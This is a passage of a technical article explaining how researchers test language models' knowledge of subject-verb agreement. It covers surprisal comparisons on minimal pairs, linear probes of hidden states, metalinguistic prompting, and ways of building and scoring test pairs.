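# Preferring the right verb and detecting the wrong one: probability tests and probes of grammatical knowledge in language models

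## Subject-verb agreement, word probabilities and hidden states

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to words in context. It learns to do this from large amounts of text, without being taught grammar, and researchers have long wanted to know how much grammar it picks up. Much of their work uses one rule of English, subject-verb agreement. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) turned this rule into a test for neural networks in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*. (An LSTM is an older kind of neural network that processes text one word at a time.) Some researchers compare the probabilities that a model gives to the right and wrong forms of a verb. Others take the numbers the model computes internally as it processes a sentence, and train a small classifier to predict from them whether the sentence contains an error.

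Nearly all the background for both methods can be explained with the sentence *The key to the cabinets is on the table* and its ungrammatical version, *The key to the cabinets are on the table*. The ungrammatical version goes back to a 1991 paper on agreement errors by the psychologists Kathryn Bock and Carol Miller. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) also opens with it.

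### The rule and what gets in its way

An English present-tense verb has to match its subject in number, as in *the key is* and *the keys are*, not *the key are* or *the keys is*. The verb *to be* also follows this rule in the past tense, with *was* and *were*, but other verbs don't. When the subject is a longer phrase, the verb agrees only with its main noun, which linguists call the head. In the running example, the subject is *the key to the cabinets* and its head is *key*, so the verb is *is*, even though *cabinets* is plural.

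*Cabinets* is an attractor, which is a noun between the subject and verb that differs in number from the subject. In *The key to the cabinet is on the table*, *cabinet* is not an attractor because it is singular like *key*. A program that matched every verb to the nearest noun before it would get this sentence right and the running example wrong.

That shortcut does well in ordinary text because most sentences are short and the verb often comes straight after its subject. Linzen and colleagues gave a network only the nouns of each sentence, and it still got the verb's number right about 95% of the time. So a high score on a random sample of sentences is weak evidence that a model finds subjects, and most of the useful evidence comes from sentences with attractors.

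Looking only at a fixed window of, say, five words also fails, because any number of words can separate a subject from its verb (*The key to the cabinets that my aunt bought years ago and never once opened is on the table*). Choosing the first noun fails when *that* replaces *to* in *the key to the cabinets*. In *the key that the cabinets need*, the verb is plural because its subject is *cabinets*. A model that handles such cases in general must have some internal equivalent of sentence structure.

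People make agreement errors too. Wang and colleagues point out that errors like the one in the ungrammatical sentence of the pair are common in natural text, and therefore in the text models learn from. According to *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025), language models have trouble with agreement in structures that people also find hard. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) found that the errors remaining in one fully trained model, Pythia-1B, came in sentences with a noun of the opposite number between the subject and the verb.

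### From text to probabilities

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a model that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for each possible next word. In their example, after *So long and thanks for*, the model gives *all* a probability of 0.44 and *the* 0.33, with the rest going to other words. The computation is easiest to follow in a small model. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, describe it for Pythia-70M, an open model built for research, and much larger models follow the same outline.

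The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (50,304 entries in Pythia-70M). Common words stay whole, and a token usually includes the space before it. *The man I saw yesterday* becomes five tokens, and the model represents each by its number in the vocabulary, for example 510 for "The" and 637 for " man". The splitting doesn't follow grammatical endings. If *key* and *keys* are both in the vocabulary, they are separate entries, and the model has to learn from how they are used that one is the plural of the other, because their numbers don't show it.

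Each token number then selects a list of numbers, 512 of them in Pythia-70M, which the model adjusted during training. This list is the token's starting hidden state. The model passes it through a series of layers (six here), and every layer adds two further lists to it. In symbols, for the token at position $j$ and layer $\ell$,

$$h_j^{\ell} = h_j^{\ell-1} + a_j^{\ell} + m_j^{\ell}$$

The term $m$ comes from a small network that works on one position at a time. The term $a$ comes from attention, the only step that moves information between positions. Attention compares the current position with itself and every earlier one, turns the match scores into weights that add up to 1, and sums information from those positions in proportion to the weights. The hidden state is the running total $h$. Solinsky and Pakhomov, who mostly study the added terms, note that common software libraries also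 return $h$ under that name. Hidden states are among the values that researchers loosely call a model's activations.

At the end the model compares the last token's final hidden state with an output vector $u_w$ for every token $w$ in the vocabulary. Leaving aside some rescaling, the probability is

$$P(w \mid \text{context}) = \frac{e^{u_w \cdot h}}{\sum_{v} e^{u_v \cdot h}}$$

where the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The score $u_w \cdot h$ that goes into the exponent is the token's logit.

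After *The key to the cabinets*, a language model predicts the next word from the hidden state at *cabinets*, but the verb has to agree with *key*, three words back. According to Yao and colleagues, any mechanism for agreement has to recognise and store the subject's number, carry it to the position of the prediction, and license the matching verb form there. Solinsky and Pakhomov sketch a plausible way this could happen in *The man I saw yesterday*. The hidden state at *man* contains a component for "singular", and attention at *yesterday* gives *man* a high weight and copies that component over. The output vectors of *is*, *does* and *says* share the component, which raises their scores. In the first example, the same mechanism would copy "singular" from *key* to *cabinets*, which also contributes a plural component of its own.

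Models that predict from left to right like this are called autoregressive, and they are the most common kind today. Each hidden state depends only on the text up to and including its own position. The state at *cabinets* is therefore the same whether the sentence continues with *is* or *are*.

Masked models, of which BERT is the most widely used, are trained to fill in a missing word from the words on both sides of it, as Jurafsky and Martin describe. Given *The key to the cabinets ___ on the table*, the model can use *on the table* as well as the subject. When it processes a complete sentence, the hidden state at every token depends on all the other tokens, so a wrong verb can affect the state even at the earlier word *key*.

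### Surprisal and the minimal pair

Researchers usually work with the logarithm of a probability. The surprisal of a word is

$$S(w) = -\log P(w \mid \text{context})$$

and the less probable the word, the higher it is. Suppose (the figures are made up) that a model gives *is* a probability of 0.20 after *The key to the cabinets*, and *are* 0.05. With logarithms to base 2 the surprisals are about 2.3 and 4.3 bits, and the gap of 2 bits means that *is* is four times as probable.

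The probability of a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, so surprisals add up along the sentence. The total is a poor measure of whether a sentence is grammatical on its own, because length and unusual content also raise it. Wang and colleagues compare the faulty *are* sentence with a grammatical one about a key too rusty to fit its keyhole, and think the faulty one is almost certainly more likely to occur. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, found the same effect in three-word sentences. GPT-2 assigned a higher surprisal to *The moons emerge* than to the ungrammatical *The moon emerge*, presumably because people mostly talk about one moon.

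The remedy is to compare two sentences that differ in one small change, which makes one of them ungrammatical. This is a minimal pair. Hu and colleagues define it by way of the message $m$ that a writer wants to express. The grammatical sentence $s$ is the correct way of putting $m$ into words. The ungrammatical sentence $s'$ must be a single error away from $s$, and $m$ must still be by far its likeliest message:

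$$P(m \mid s', G = 0) > 1 - \delta$$

for some small $\delta$, where $G = 0$ means that something went wrong in putting the message into words. The running example fits well. Anyone who reads *The key to the cabinets are on the table* knows what the writer meant, and one word needs correcting.

In an autoregressive model everything before the verb is identical in the two sentences and cancels out of the comparison. What remains is the difference in surprisal at the verb, plus whatever small difference the verb makes to *on the table*. Many tests drop the second part and ask only whether

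$$P(\text{is} \mid \text{The key to the cabinets}) > P(\text{are} \mid \text{The key to the cabinets})$$

Yao and colleagues count a model as correct only if it gives *is* a higher probability than *are* when the subject is *key*, and the reverse when the subject is *keys*. Without the second condition, a model that always favoured singular verbs would pass, and their models did always favour singular verbs very early in training.

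### Probes, and three things they could read

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states while the model's own weights stay fixed, or frozen. The usual probe is linear. For a hidden state $h$ it computes

$$p(y = 1 \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

where $y = 1$ stands for the property of interest, and the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ are all there is to train: 513 numbers for a hidden state of 512. (This $w$ is a list of weights, no longer a word.) The function $\sigma$ squeezes any score into the range from 0 to 1. Geometrically, $w$ is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe checks how far along it a given state lies.

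Wang and colleagues fit $w$ and $b$ by logistic regression, which finds the values that make the correct labels most probable, with a penalty on large weights to discourage overfitting. Li and Kim (2026) use an even simpler method in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*. They shift the hidden states so that the average is zero, then compute the mean state of the grammatical sentences, $\mu^1$, and of the ungrammatical ones, $\mu^0$. The difference $\theta = \mu^1 - \mu^0$ is the probe, and a sentence counts as grammatical if $\theta \cdot h > 0$.

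When Li and Kim know which word reveals the error, they read the hidden state at that word. As a control, they also read it one token earlier, before the error has occurred. In the running pair, that earlier token is *cabinets*, where an autoregressive model has identical states for both sentences, so no probe could tell them apart.

It matters even more what the labels are, because the same formula will fit any labels. Three properties are easy to mix up in the case of agreement:

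| Sentence | Subject's number | Verb's number | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key to the cabinets is on the table | singular | singular | no |
| The key to the cabinets are on the table | singular | plural | yes |
| The keys to the cabinets is on the table | plural | singular | yes |
| The keys to the cabinets are on the table | plural | plural | no |

A number probe is trained to predict either of the middle columns, and an error probe is trained to predict the last column. Early number probes, such as those in *Under the Hood* (2018), were called diagnostic classifiers.

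Language models can represent the subject's number in a very simple form. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, studied six models, from the smallest GPT-2 to a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters, and scored each prompt by adding the logits of *are* and *were* and subtracting those of *is* and *was*. In all six, a single direction in the last token's hidden state controls this score. The direction acts before any verb has appeared, so it indicates which verb form should come next rather than whether a verb already in the sentence is wrong.

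Davis, Bryant and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for targeted syntactic knowledge through grammatical error detection*, describe detecting an agreement error as identifying the verb, its subject and the number of each, and then checking whether the two numbers agree. A linear probe cannot do that last step, so the hidden state must already encode whether they agree. To see why, let $s$ and $v$ be the grammatical numbers of the subject and verb, with $+1$ for singular and $-1$ for plural, and suppose that a hidden state contains these two values along separate directions and nothing else useful. The probe's score is then $\alpha s + \beta v + b$. To flag both kinds of error, the score must be positive for $(s, v) = (1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$, and adding those two scores gives $2b > 0$. To pass both correct sentences, it must be negative for $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$, which gives $2b < 0$, so no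 weights satisfy both conditions.

Even if a model encodes the subject's number and the verb's number perfectly, a linear probe for agreement errors could still fail. If the probe succeeds, either the model's layers have combined the two numbers into a signal of mismatch, or the sentences contain some other cue to the answer.

One test of subject-verb agreement checks whether a model gives a higher probability to the singular or the plural verb after *The key to the cabinets*. Another puts the wrong form in the sentence and checks whether the error can be detected from the model's hidden states.

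## Why preferring the right verb and noticing a wrong one are different abilities

To choose between *is* and *are* after *The key to the cabinets*, a language model needs one grammatical fact, the number of the subject, $s$. The model passes the preference test if it gives the higher probability to the verb that agrees with $s$.

Once the verb has appeared, its number, $v$, matters too. With $+1$ for singular and $-1$ for plural, the sentence is correct when the two numbers agree, so that $sv = +1$, and it contains an error when $sv = -1$. One number alone isn't enough to detect an error, because *are* is right after *keys* and wrong after *key*. A model has to keep $s$ available for at least one more word, read $v$ off the verb, and combine the two. It doesn't need to combine them to predict the verb, so it could predict verbs almost perfectly and still have no internal sign of the error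 in *The key to the cabinets are*.

### How far a weighted sum can get

A linear probe that uses only $s$ and $v$ has a score of the form $\alpha s + \beta v + b$. It cannot classify all four kinds of sentence correctly, but it can get three right. With $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = -1$ and $b = -1$, *the key are* scores 1, both correct sentences score −1, and *the keys is* scores −3. This probe detects every plural verb after a singular subject and misses every singular verb after a plural subject.

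If the four kinds of sentence are equally common, that gives 75% accuracy. But singular subjects are more common in natural text. They made up 68% of the subjects in the Wikipedia sentences that Linzen and colleagues collected. If a researcher made half of such sentences ungrammatical by switching the verb, the same one-sided probe would be right on 84% of them, even though it has no access to agreement.

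The failure shows up on minimal pairs. The faulty sentence's score minus the correct sentence's score is $-2\beta$ when the subject is singular and $2\beta$ when it is plural. Only one of these differences can be positive, so with equal numbers of singular and plural subjects the probe ranks exactly half of the pairs correctly, the same as guessing.

If a linear error probe classifies all four cases correctly, and no other cue in the sentences explains this, the hidden state must have another direction along which the product $sv$ varies, which we call a match feature.

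With a nonlinear probe the inference fails. Consider the score

$$\max(0,\ s - v - 1) + \max(0,\ v - s - 1)$$

The mismatch between the subject's number $s$ and the verb's number $v$ is 1 for *the key are* and *the keys is*, and 0 for both correct sentences. A neural network can compute it with two hidden units. A probe with a hidden layer can therefore take $s$ and $v$ from the model and compare them itself, so its success shows only that the model encodes both numbers. This is a much weaker finding than that the model encodes the mismatch, because the verb itself gives $v$, and the model already needed $s$ one word earlier to predict the verb's number.

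A linear probe can't compute the match itself, but the model may compute it without using it. Its layers contain many units like the two above, and any that responds to both $s$ and $v$ may produce some trace of their product. *Mismatch* is an exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two things holds. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, a post on the Alignment Forum, discusses the idea that language models linearly represent XORs even of unrelated features. The number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of features, so a model could hardly dedicate capacity to all of them. One explanation in the post is that they arise by accident or as a side effect of some other useful computation. A linear probe would find a match feature that arose this way, even if no later layer depended on it. Only an intervention, which changes the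 hidden state and observes the output, can settle whether later layers depend on the feature.

### Where surprisal makes the comparison

Surprisal at the verb can separate the two faulty sentences from the two correct ones even in a model that has no match feature. Suppose the hidden state at *cabinets* contains $s$ along some direction, and the output vectors of the verb forms contain $\kappa v$ along the same direction, where $\kappa$ is a positive number. The logit of each verb form then includes the term $\kappa s v$. If the forms differ in nothing else, the share of their joint probability that goes to form $v$ is

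$$\frac{P(v)}{P(v) + P(-v)} = \frac{e^{\kappa s v}}{e^{\kappa s v} + e^{-\kappa s v}} = \sigma(2\kappa s v)$$

With the made-up probabilities of 0.20 for *is* and 0.05 for *are*, $e^{2\kappa}$ is 4. The product $sv$ comes from multiplying the hidden state by an output vector that changes with the verb. A linear probe cannot do this because its weights are the same for every sentence.

The model computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary before it receives the verb. The training program, or the researcher in an experiment, then looks up the probability of the verb that did arrive and finds that it is low. At the next position the model receives *are* as its input, but its layers don't have to retain the low probability it gave that word. High surprisal at the verb means that the verb fits the prediction badly, but it doesn't imply that the model's state at the verb contains any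 record of the misfit.

Surprisal can make a model look as if it treats errors specially. People read an ungrammatical sentence faster when it contains an attractor, but an attractor doesn't slow them down in a grammatical one. According to *Neural Networks as Cognitive Models of the Processing of Syntactic Constraints*, language models are likewise more susceptible to attractors in ungrammatical sentences. The logarithm alone would push surprisals in that direction. Suppose an attractor shifts 0.03 of probability from the right verb to the wrong one, so that *is* falls from 0.20 to 0.17 and *are* rises from 0.02 to 0.05. The surprisal of *is* then rises by about 0.2 bits and that of *are* falls by about 1.3, without the model having to detect an error.

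### What training rewards

An autoregressive model learns by predicting each next word, and its loss at each step is the surprisal of the actual word. When it predicts the verb badly, training adjusts the computation at *cabinets* and earlier words. The hidden state at the verb affects only the predictions of later words, so marking an error there reduces the loss only if the error helps to predict those words.

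Noticing an error may help a model predict the following text a little, since a text with one error probably has others. The error also leaves unclear what the writer meant, for example one key or several, and this could decide between *it* and *they* in the next sentence. In their 2025 paper on string probability, Hu and colleagues treat an ungrammatical string as having only a distribution over the messages the writer may have intended, with no message of its own. On that view, a model gains mostly by working out the intended message, and a signal that something is wrong would be useful only as a step towards that.

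Training pushes masked models somewhat more toward checking the words they see. BERT's training selects 15% of the tokens for the model to restore. It masks most of these, but replaces one in ten with a random token and leaves another one in ten unchanged, so BERT has to allow for a visible word being wrong. A random token is seldom the other form of the right verb, though, and a wildly misplaced word is much easier to spot than *are* in place of *is*. ELECTRA, a relative of BERT, is trained most directly to detect wrong words. For every token, it learns to judge whether a smaller model has replaced the original, and the replacements can include plausible ones such as *are* for *is*.

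Chat models are autoregressive models trained further on instructions and on people's ratings of their answers. If the instructions include requests to correct a text, the model has to find errors to do well. Davis and colleagues used error probes to investigate how much of this ability ends up in the hidden state at the verb.

### Four ways of training one small network

Linzen and colleagues (2016) showed how much the task matters by training the same kind of network, an LSTM with only 50 hidden units, in four ways. They gathered about 1.35 million Wikipedia sentences with a present-tense verb, using 9% for training and keeping 90% for testing so that rare constructions would turn up often enough.

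| Training objective | What the network receives | What it has to produce | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number prediction | *The keys to the cabinet* | singular or plural | 0.83% |
| Verb inflection | the same words, plus the verb in its singular form | singular or plural | 0.8% |
| Grammaticality judgment | *The keys to the cabinet are here* | grammatical or ungrammatical | 2.5% |
| Language modelling | *The keys to the cabinet* | the next word | 6.78% |

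For language modelling, the error rate is the share of test sentences in which the network gave the wrong verb form a higher probability than the right one.

Verb inflection is slightly easier than number prediction because the verb's meaning can help identify the subject. In *People from the capital often eat pizza*, only *people* could be eating.

For grammaticality judgment, the researchers switched the number of the verb in half of the training sentences to make them ungrammatical. The network read each whole sentence and then received one label, which didn't indicate which word mattered. It made three times as many errors as in number prediction. This is consistent with the extra step of matching the verb's number to the subject's, but the errors could have other causes. The network also had to find the relevant verb by itself, and a few of the altered sentences were still acceptable,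 since some dialects allow a plural verb after a word like *group*.

When Linzen and colleagues trained models only on sentences with at least one noun between subject and verb, number prediction improved, and its errors on sentences with one attractor fell from 4.1% to 3.0%. Grammaticality judgment, however, became slightly worse. They called these results tentative.

The language model performed worst, behind even the networks that received only the nouns of each sentence, though those networks, unlike the language model, were trained on verb number. On the hardest sentences, which had several attractors, it did worse than chance, so the attractors were misleading it.

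The small language model may have done poorly because of its size, so Linzen and colleagues also tested a Google model with 1.04 billion parameters, which was the state of the art at the time. On 500 sentences with a single attractor, the Google model preferred the wrong verb 28.5% of the time, compared with 32.6% for the small model. With four attractors, the Google model did worse than a rule that always picks the singular. The researchers concluded that predicting words was not enough to learn agreement, and that networks needed more direct supervision.

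It is easy to misread the other three rows of the table. In each of them the labels adjusted every weight in the network, including the lists of numbers for individual words. Researchers call this end-to-end training, and it means that the networks are not probes of a language model. A probe leaves the model as it is and reads off what is already there, whereas these networks could develop whatever the labels called for, match feature included. The 2.5% error rate shows that an LSTM can learn to detect agreement errors when someone labels them. It provides no evidence that a model which only learned to predict words marks them in its hidden states. (The paper does speak of "probing" the networks, but only in the everyday sense of investigating them.)

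Kuncoro, Dyer and colleagues (2018) overturned the verdict on language modelling in *LSTMs Can Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies Well, But Modeling Structure Makes Them Better*. They ran the same diagnostic and found that LSTMs do learn these dependencies if they have enough capacity. Supplying information about sentence structure didn't improve accuracy by itself, but building the structure into the network's architecture did. Jia (2019), who discussed the paper for a Stanford reading group under the same title, concluded that neural language models do learn to model syntax. Capacity can't be the only factor, because the much larger Google model had done badly. Its training text may also have mattered, since it learned from news and the test sentences came from Wikipedia.

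Gulordava and colleagues found a similar result with a network trained only to predict words, which still got agreement largely right. *Language in vivo vs. in silico* (Dentella, Günther and Leivada, 2025) describes this result and a follow-up in which Mitchell and Bowers retrained the network on English text altered to contain structures no natural language allows. The network learned agreement from this text as well. So success on the preference test doesn't imply that a model learns language under the same constraints as people.

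### Asking the model

A third way to test a model's grammar is to ask it whether a sentence is grammatical, as linguists have long done with people. The researcher gives the model a prompt such as "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" and scores its answer. Researchers call this metalinguistic prompting because the prompt is a question about language.

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) uses agreement as its first example. The direct method compares the probabilities of *is* and *are* after *The keys to the cabinet*. The prompting method puts the same words into a question about which word is most likely to come next. A model that handled the question perfectly would give identical probabilities with both methods, but this is not guaranteed. Prompting also requires the model to understand the question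 and report the outcome. Li and Kim likewise treat giving a judgment as a separate ability from having the grammatical distinction.

Hu and Levy tested six models (three Flan-T5 models and three from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series) on word prediction, plausibility and syntax. Reading the probabilities directly nearly always gave the best score. Prompts did better when they showed both members of a minimal pair than when they asked about one sentence at a time. The further a prompt was from plain next-word prediction, the less its results correlated with the probabilities. Hu and Levy concluded that failing a prompted test can't show that a model lacks the grammatical knowledge being tested. They didn't give the models worked examples in the prompt, which might have helped, and they tried only three kinds of prompt.

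When asked whether a sentence is grammatical, the model decides between *Yes* and *No* by comparing two logits. Their difference is $(u_{\text{yes}} - u_{\text{no}}) \cdot h$, where $h$ is the hidden state at the end of the prompt. Because this score is linear in $h$, it follows from the match derivation that if the model answers correctly for both kinds of error and both kinds of correct sentence, $h$ must contain a match feature or some equivalent cue. However, the model may have computed that cue only after reading the question, so a correct answer doesn't show that the hidden state at the verb contained it.

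The best-known negative result is Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*. They asked three OpenAI models (text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT) whether each of 80 sentences was grammatical, ten times per sentence. The sentences covered eight phenomena, with five grammatical and five ungrammatical examples of each. Accuracy was 57%. The models answered *yes* 74.7% of the time, and none was above chance on the ungrammatical sentences overall. The 80 people who judged the same sentences were much better at rejecting the ungrammatical ones, and their answers varied less when a sentence was repeated. Plural attraction was the only phenomenon where the models beat chance on ungrammatical sentences. Dentella and colleagues attribute this to agreement being easy to define by which words occur together.

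They anticipated the objection that the models might not have understood the task. They argued that if any test that works for people may be dismissed as unsuitable for models, the claim that models have human-like language becomes impossible to refute. They also argued that if fluent output counts as evidence for grammatical knowledge, poor judgments should count against it. The second argument is a fair reply to claims of human-like ability in general. It is weaker against the narrower claim that a model has learned agreement, because a model could learn agreement even if the word *grammatical* never appeared in its training data.

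Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, turned the material into minimal pairs and compared probabilities. The models scored at or near the ceiling on everything except centre embedding (clauses nested inside clauses), where people were also below chance. When the models were given the exact prompt that the human participants had seen, all but text-davinci-002 lost their bias towards *yes*. Both davinci models stayed near chance, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than the people.

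In *Reply to Hu et al* (2024), Leivada, Günther and Dentella objected to the scoring, which had counted the reply "I will be meeting with John and Karen C" as a correct use of the letter C. They mainly argued that comparing a pair of sentences gives only a relative judgment, whereas a sentence is either grammatical or not. If surprisal indicates grammaticality, some cutoff should separate good sentences from bad ones. The best cutoff they found classified only 58% to 60% of the sentences correctly.

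Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that no probability cutoff should be expected to separate grammatical from ungrammatical strings, because probability also depends on how likely the message is. In addition, grammatical sentences can be of any length and become less probable as they grow, so some will always be less probable than any given ungrammatical string with a probability above zero. Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, still reject probability as a proxy for grammaticality, based on new tests of eight models that included odd but grammatical sentences. The two sides largely agree about the facts on single sentences but disagree about whether comparing the sentences in a pair is a legitimate test. For subject-verb agreement it is, because the two sentences differ only in the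 form of the verb.

Larger models have weakened the case that prompting always underestimates knowledge. In Dentella and colleagues' 2025 follow-up study, ChatGPT-4 judged 80% of the sentences correctly and people 76%. Its lead came from the grammatical sentences, and its answers changed more often than people's when a question was repeated (12.5% against 9.6%). The tests date from September 2023, so the model is now old. The human standard is also in dispute. *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements* reports ratings from 120 people for sentences whose labels the critics had assigned themselves, including cases of agreement attraction. People's ratings differed from those labels, and GPT-4o's ratings were close to people's.

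*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) compares probability tests with prompting in 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. All the models scored above chance with both methods. Probabilities gave better results below 70 billion parameters, and prompting did from 70 billion upwards. Yet the two methods often disagreed about individual pairs. Cohen's kappa was about 0.25, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement.

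Song and colleagues then checked whether a model's answers draw on its own probabilities. If they did, the answers should match those probabilities better than they match the probabilities of a very similar model, such as one with the same design but a different random starting point. They found no such advantage. This suggests that a model answering "Is this sentence grammatical?" isn't reporting the probability it would give the sentence, though the result doesn't rule out a weak link.

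The latest comparison found a similar pattern. In *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, Pasternak (2026) tested 17 models on stress placement. For example, *Phil gave a book to the SENATOR* is a good answer to *Who did Phil give a book to?*, but *Phil gave a BOOK to the senator* is odd. Comparing the sentences' probabilities gave above-chance accuracy in every model, while small models did badly with prompts. But in some larger models, asking which sentence was better gave much higher scores than comparing probabilities. The best score was 95.3%, from Gemma 4 31B.

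Pasternak's explanation is that models rarely produce unprompted capitals or bold type, which distorts the probabilities, but can judge such text without having to produce it. When random symbols replaced the usual markers, the choice prompt significantly beat the probabilities in twelve cases, up from five. Accuracy on yes/no questions about single sentences, the format closest to error detection, stayed around chance. Pasternak compares probabilities to a speaker's production and prompting to comprehension. Both members of each pair in this study are grammatical, so it bears on agreement only indirectly. The problem with unusual text should matter little for *is* and *are*, which are among the most common words in English.

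The table below matches claims about a model and agreement to the tests that bear on them.

| Claim | Test that bears on it | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model favours the verb form that agrees with the subject | Preference test, with singular and plural subjects and with attractors | Whether its states register a wrong verb |
| The model's state before the verb contains the subject's number | Number probe at the last word before the verb | Whether the prediction depends on it |
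| The verb is unexpected in its context | Surprisal at the verb | Whether the model itself makes the comparison |
| The state at the verb contains both numbers | Number probes, or a nonlinear error probe | Whether the model has combined them |
| The state at the verb marks the mismatch | Linear error probe on both kinds of error | Whether another cue explains the success, and whether later layers use the signal |
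| The model uses the number or the mismatch | Intervention on the hidden state | Whether it has other routes to the same output |
| The model can report an error | Yes/no prompt on correct and faulty sentences | Whether a wrong answer reflects missing grammar or trouble with the question |
| A type of network can learn agreement from labels | End-to-end training, as in Linzen and colleagues' supervised networks | What a language model learns from text alone |

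## Testing which verb form the model prefers

A preference test needs a list of minimal pairs, a rule for scoring the two sentences in each pair, and a model whose word probabilities the researcher can read. The researcher doesn't train anything. The result is the share of pairs in which the grammatical sentence gets the higher score. The choice of verbs alone can change one model's result by twenty percentage points.

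### Building the pairs

Linzen and colleagues made their pairs by taking real sentences from Wikipedia and switching a verb between singular and plural. Natural sentences with attractors are rare, and finding the subject requires a grammatical analysis of each sentence. Programs that produce these analyses make more mistakes on complex sentences, which matter most for the test.

For these reasons Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, generated their sentences from templates. The simplest template is *the* followed by a noun (*author*, *pilot*) and a verb (*laughs*, *smiles*), and a program fills the slots from word lists in every possible combination. Separate lists for people and things prevent sentences like *the apple laughs*. The templates produced about 350,000 sentence pairs, covering agreement and two other rules of English.

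Templates also make it easy to balance the set. When there is a second noun, Marvin and Linzen include all four combinations of number:

- *The farmer near the parent smiles/smile*
- *The farmer near the parents smiles/smile*
- *The farmers near the parent smile/smiles*
- *The farmers near the parents smile/smiles*

Only the middle two contain an attractor, but the other two are also needed. A model might always prefer the singular verb because it is more frequent, or prefer the plural whenever two nouns precede the verb, which works for *the farmer and the parent smile*. It might also match the verb to the nearest noun. Each of these shortcuts gets exactly half the pairs right on the balanced set.

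An attractor can also mislead a model when it comes before the subject. In *The bankers knew the officer smiles*, the attractor *bankers* comes first and the subject *officer* is next to the verb. A model that simply matches the verb to the first noun would pass a test set that contained only phrases like *the key to the cabinets*.

Sentences generated from templates can have flaws their makers don't foresee, so it helps to have people check some of them. For *BLiMP*, Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) had twenty people judge five pairs from each template. They kept a template only if most judges agreed with the intended answer on at least four of the five pairs, which ruled out two templates.

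### Choosing the score

Let $c$ be the words before the verb, $v_+$ and $v_-$ the right and wrong verb forms, and $r$ the rest of the sentence. The simplest score uses the verb alone:

$$\Delta_{\text{verb}} = \log P(v_+ \mid c) - \log P(v_- \mid c)$$

The model passes if the score is above zero. The score works only when the two sentences differ in a single word and everything that determines the correct form comes before that word. Subject-verb agreement in ordinary English statements meets both conditions, but many other grammatical rules don't. In Marvin and Linzen's example, *No students have ever lived here* and *Most students have ever lived here* differ in the first word, but the second sentence becomes ungrammatical only at *ever*.

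They therefore compare the probabilities of whole sentences. For an agreement pair in an autoregressive model this gives

$$\Delta_{\text{sentence}} = \Delta_{\text{verb}} + \log P(r \mid c, v_+) - \log P(r \mid c, v_-)$$

and the added part can overturn the verdict at the verb. Warstadt and colleagues give the example *The cats are numerous*. The phrase *are numerous* is much more common than *is numerous*, so a model could prefer the right sentence even if it had given *is* the higher probability after *The cats*. The opposite happens too. One of their models, Transformer-XL, did much worse on agreement with whole sentences than with the verb alone, which suggests that the irrelevant ending often reversed a correct preference.

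Averaged over many kinds of grammatical rule, the two scores gave similar results, and Warstadt and colleagues saw no strong reason to stop scoring whole sentences, which works for every template. For agreement alone, the verb-only score is cleaner, because the whole-sentence score also includes the probabilities of the words after the verb, which mostly reflect how well those words fit that verb form.

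A variant keeps the verb and changes the subject, comparing $P(\text{eats} \mid \text{The cat})$ with $P(\text{eats} \mid \text{The cats})$. Since the verb is the same in both, how common that form is in general doesn't affect the comparison.

Masked models need a different procedure. Goldberg (2019), in *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities*, gave BERT the complete sentence with the verb blanked out and compared

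$$\log P(v_+ \mid c, \_, r) - \log P(v_- \mid c, \_, r)$$

Both probabilities have the same denominator, so comparing the two logits gives the same answer. The words after the verb, $r$, can reveal which form is correct, as the plural noun *gifts* does in *The keys are gifts*. Goldberg excluded natural sentences with *is* and *are* for this reason, and found that scores were generally a little higher when they were included. Even without them, BERT can use the words after the verb, which an autoregressive model hasn't yet processed, so the test isn't quite the same for the two kinds of model.

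Some evaluations divide the sentence's log probability by its number of tokens, $T$:

$$\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(w_t \mid w_{<t})$$

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large benchmark collection, scores minimal pairs by dividing each sentence's log probability by its number of tokens. This can reverse the result when the two sentences have different numbers of tokens. Suppose the right sentence has 10 tokens and a log probability of −30, and the wrong one has 12 tokens and a log probability of −33. The right sentence is more probable, but its average of −3.0 per token is lower than the wrong one's −2.75. Extra tokens that are easy to predict raise the average, even when they come from splitting a wrong verb form into more pieces. The total log probability is therefore a safer score for agreement pairs.

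### Verbs that the vocabulary splits

Common verbs are single tokens, but a rare one may not be. Suppose that a vocabulary contains *glimmer* and that *glimmers* consists of *glimmer* followed by *s*. Then

$$P(\text{glimmers} \mid c) = P(\text{glimmer} \mid c) \cdot P(\text{s} \mid c, \text{glimmer}) \le P(\text{glimmer} \mid c)$$

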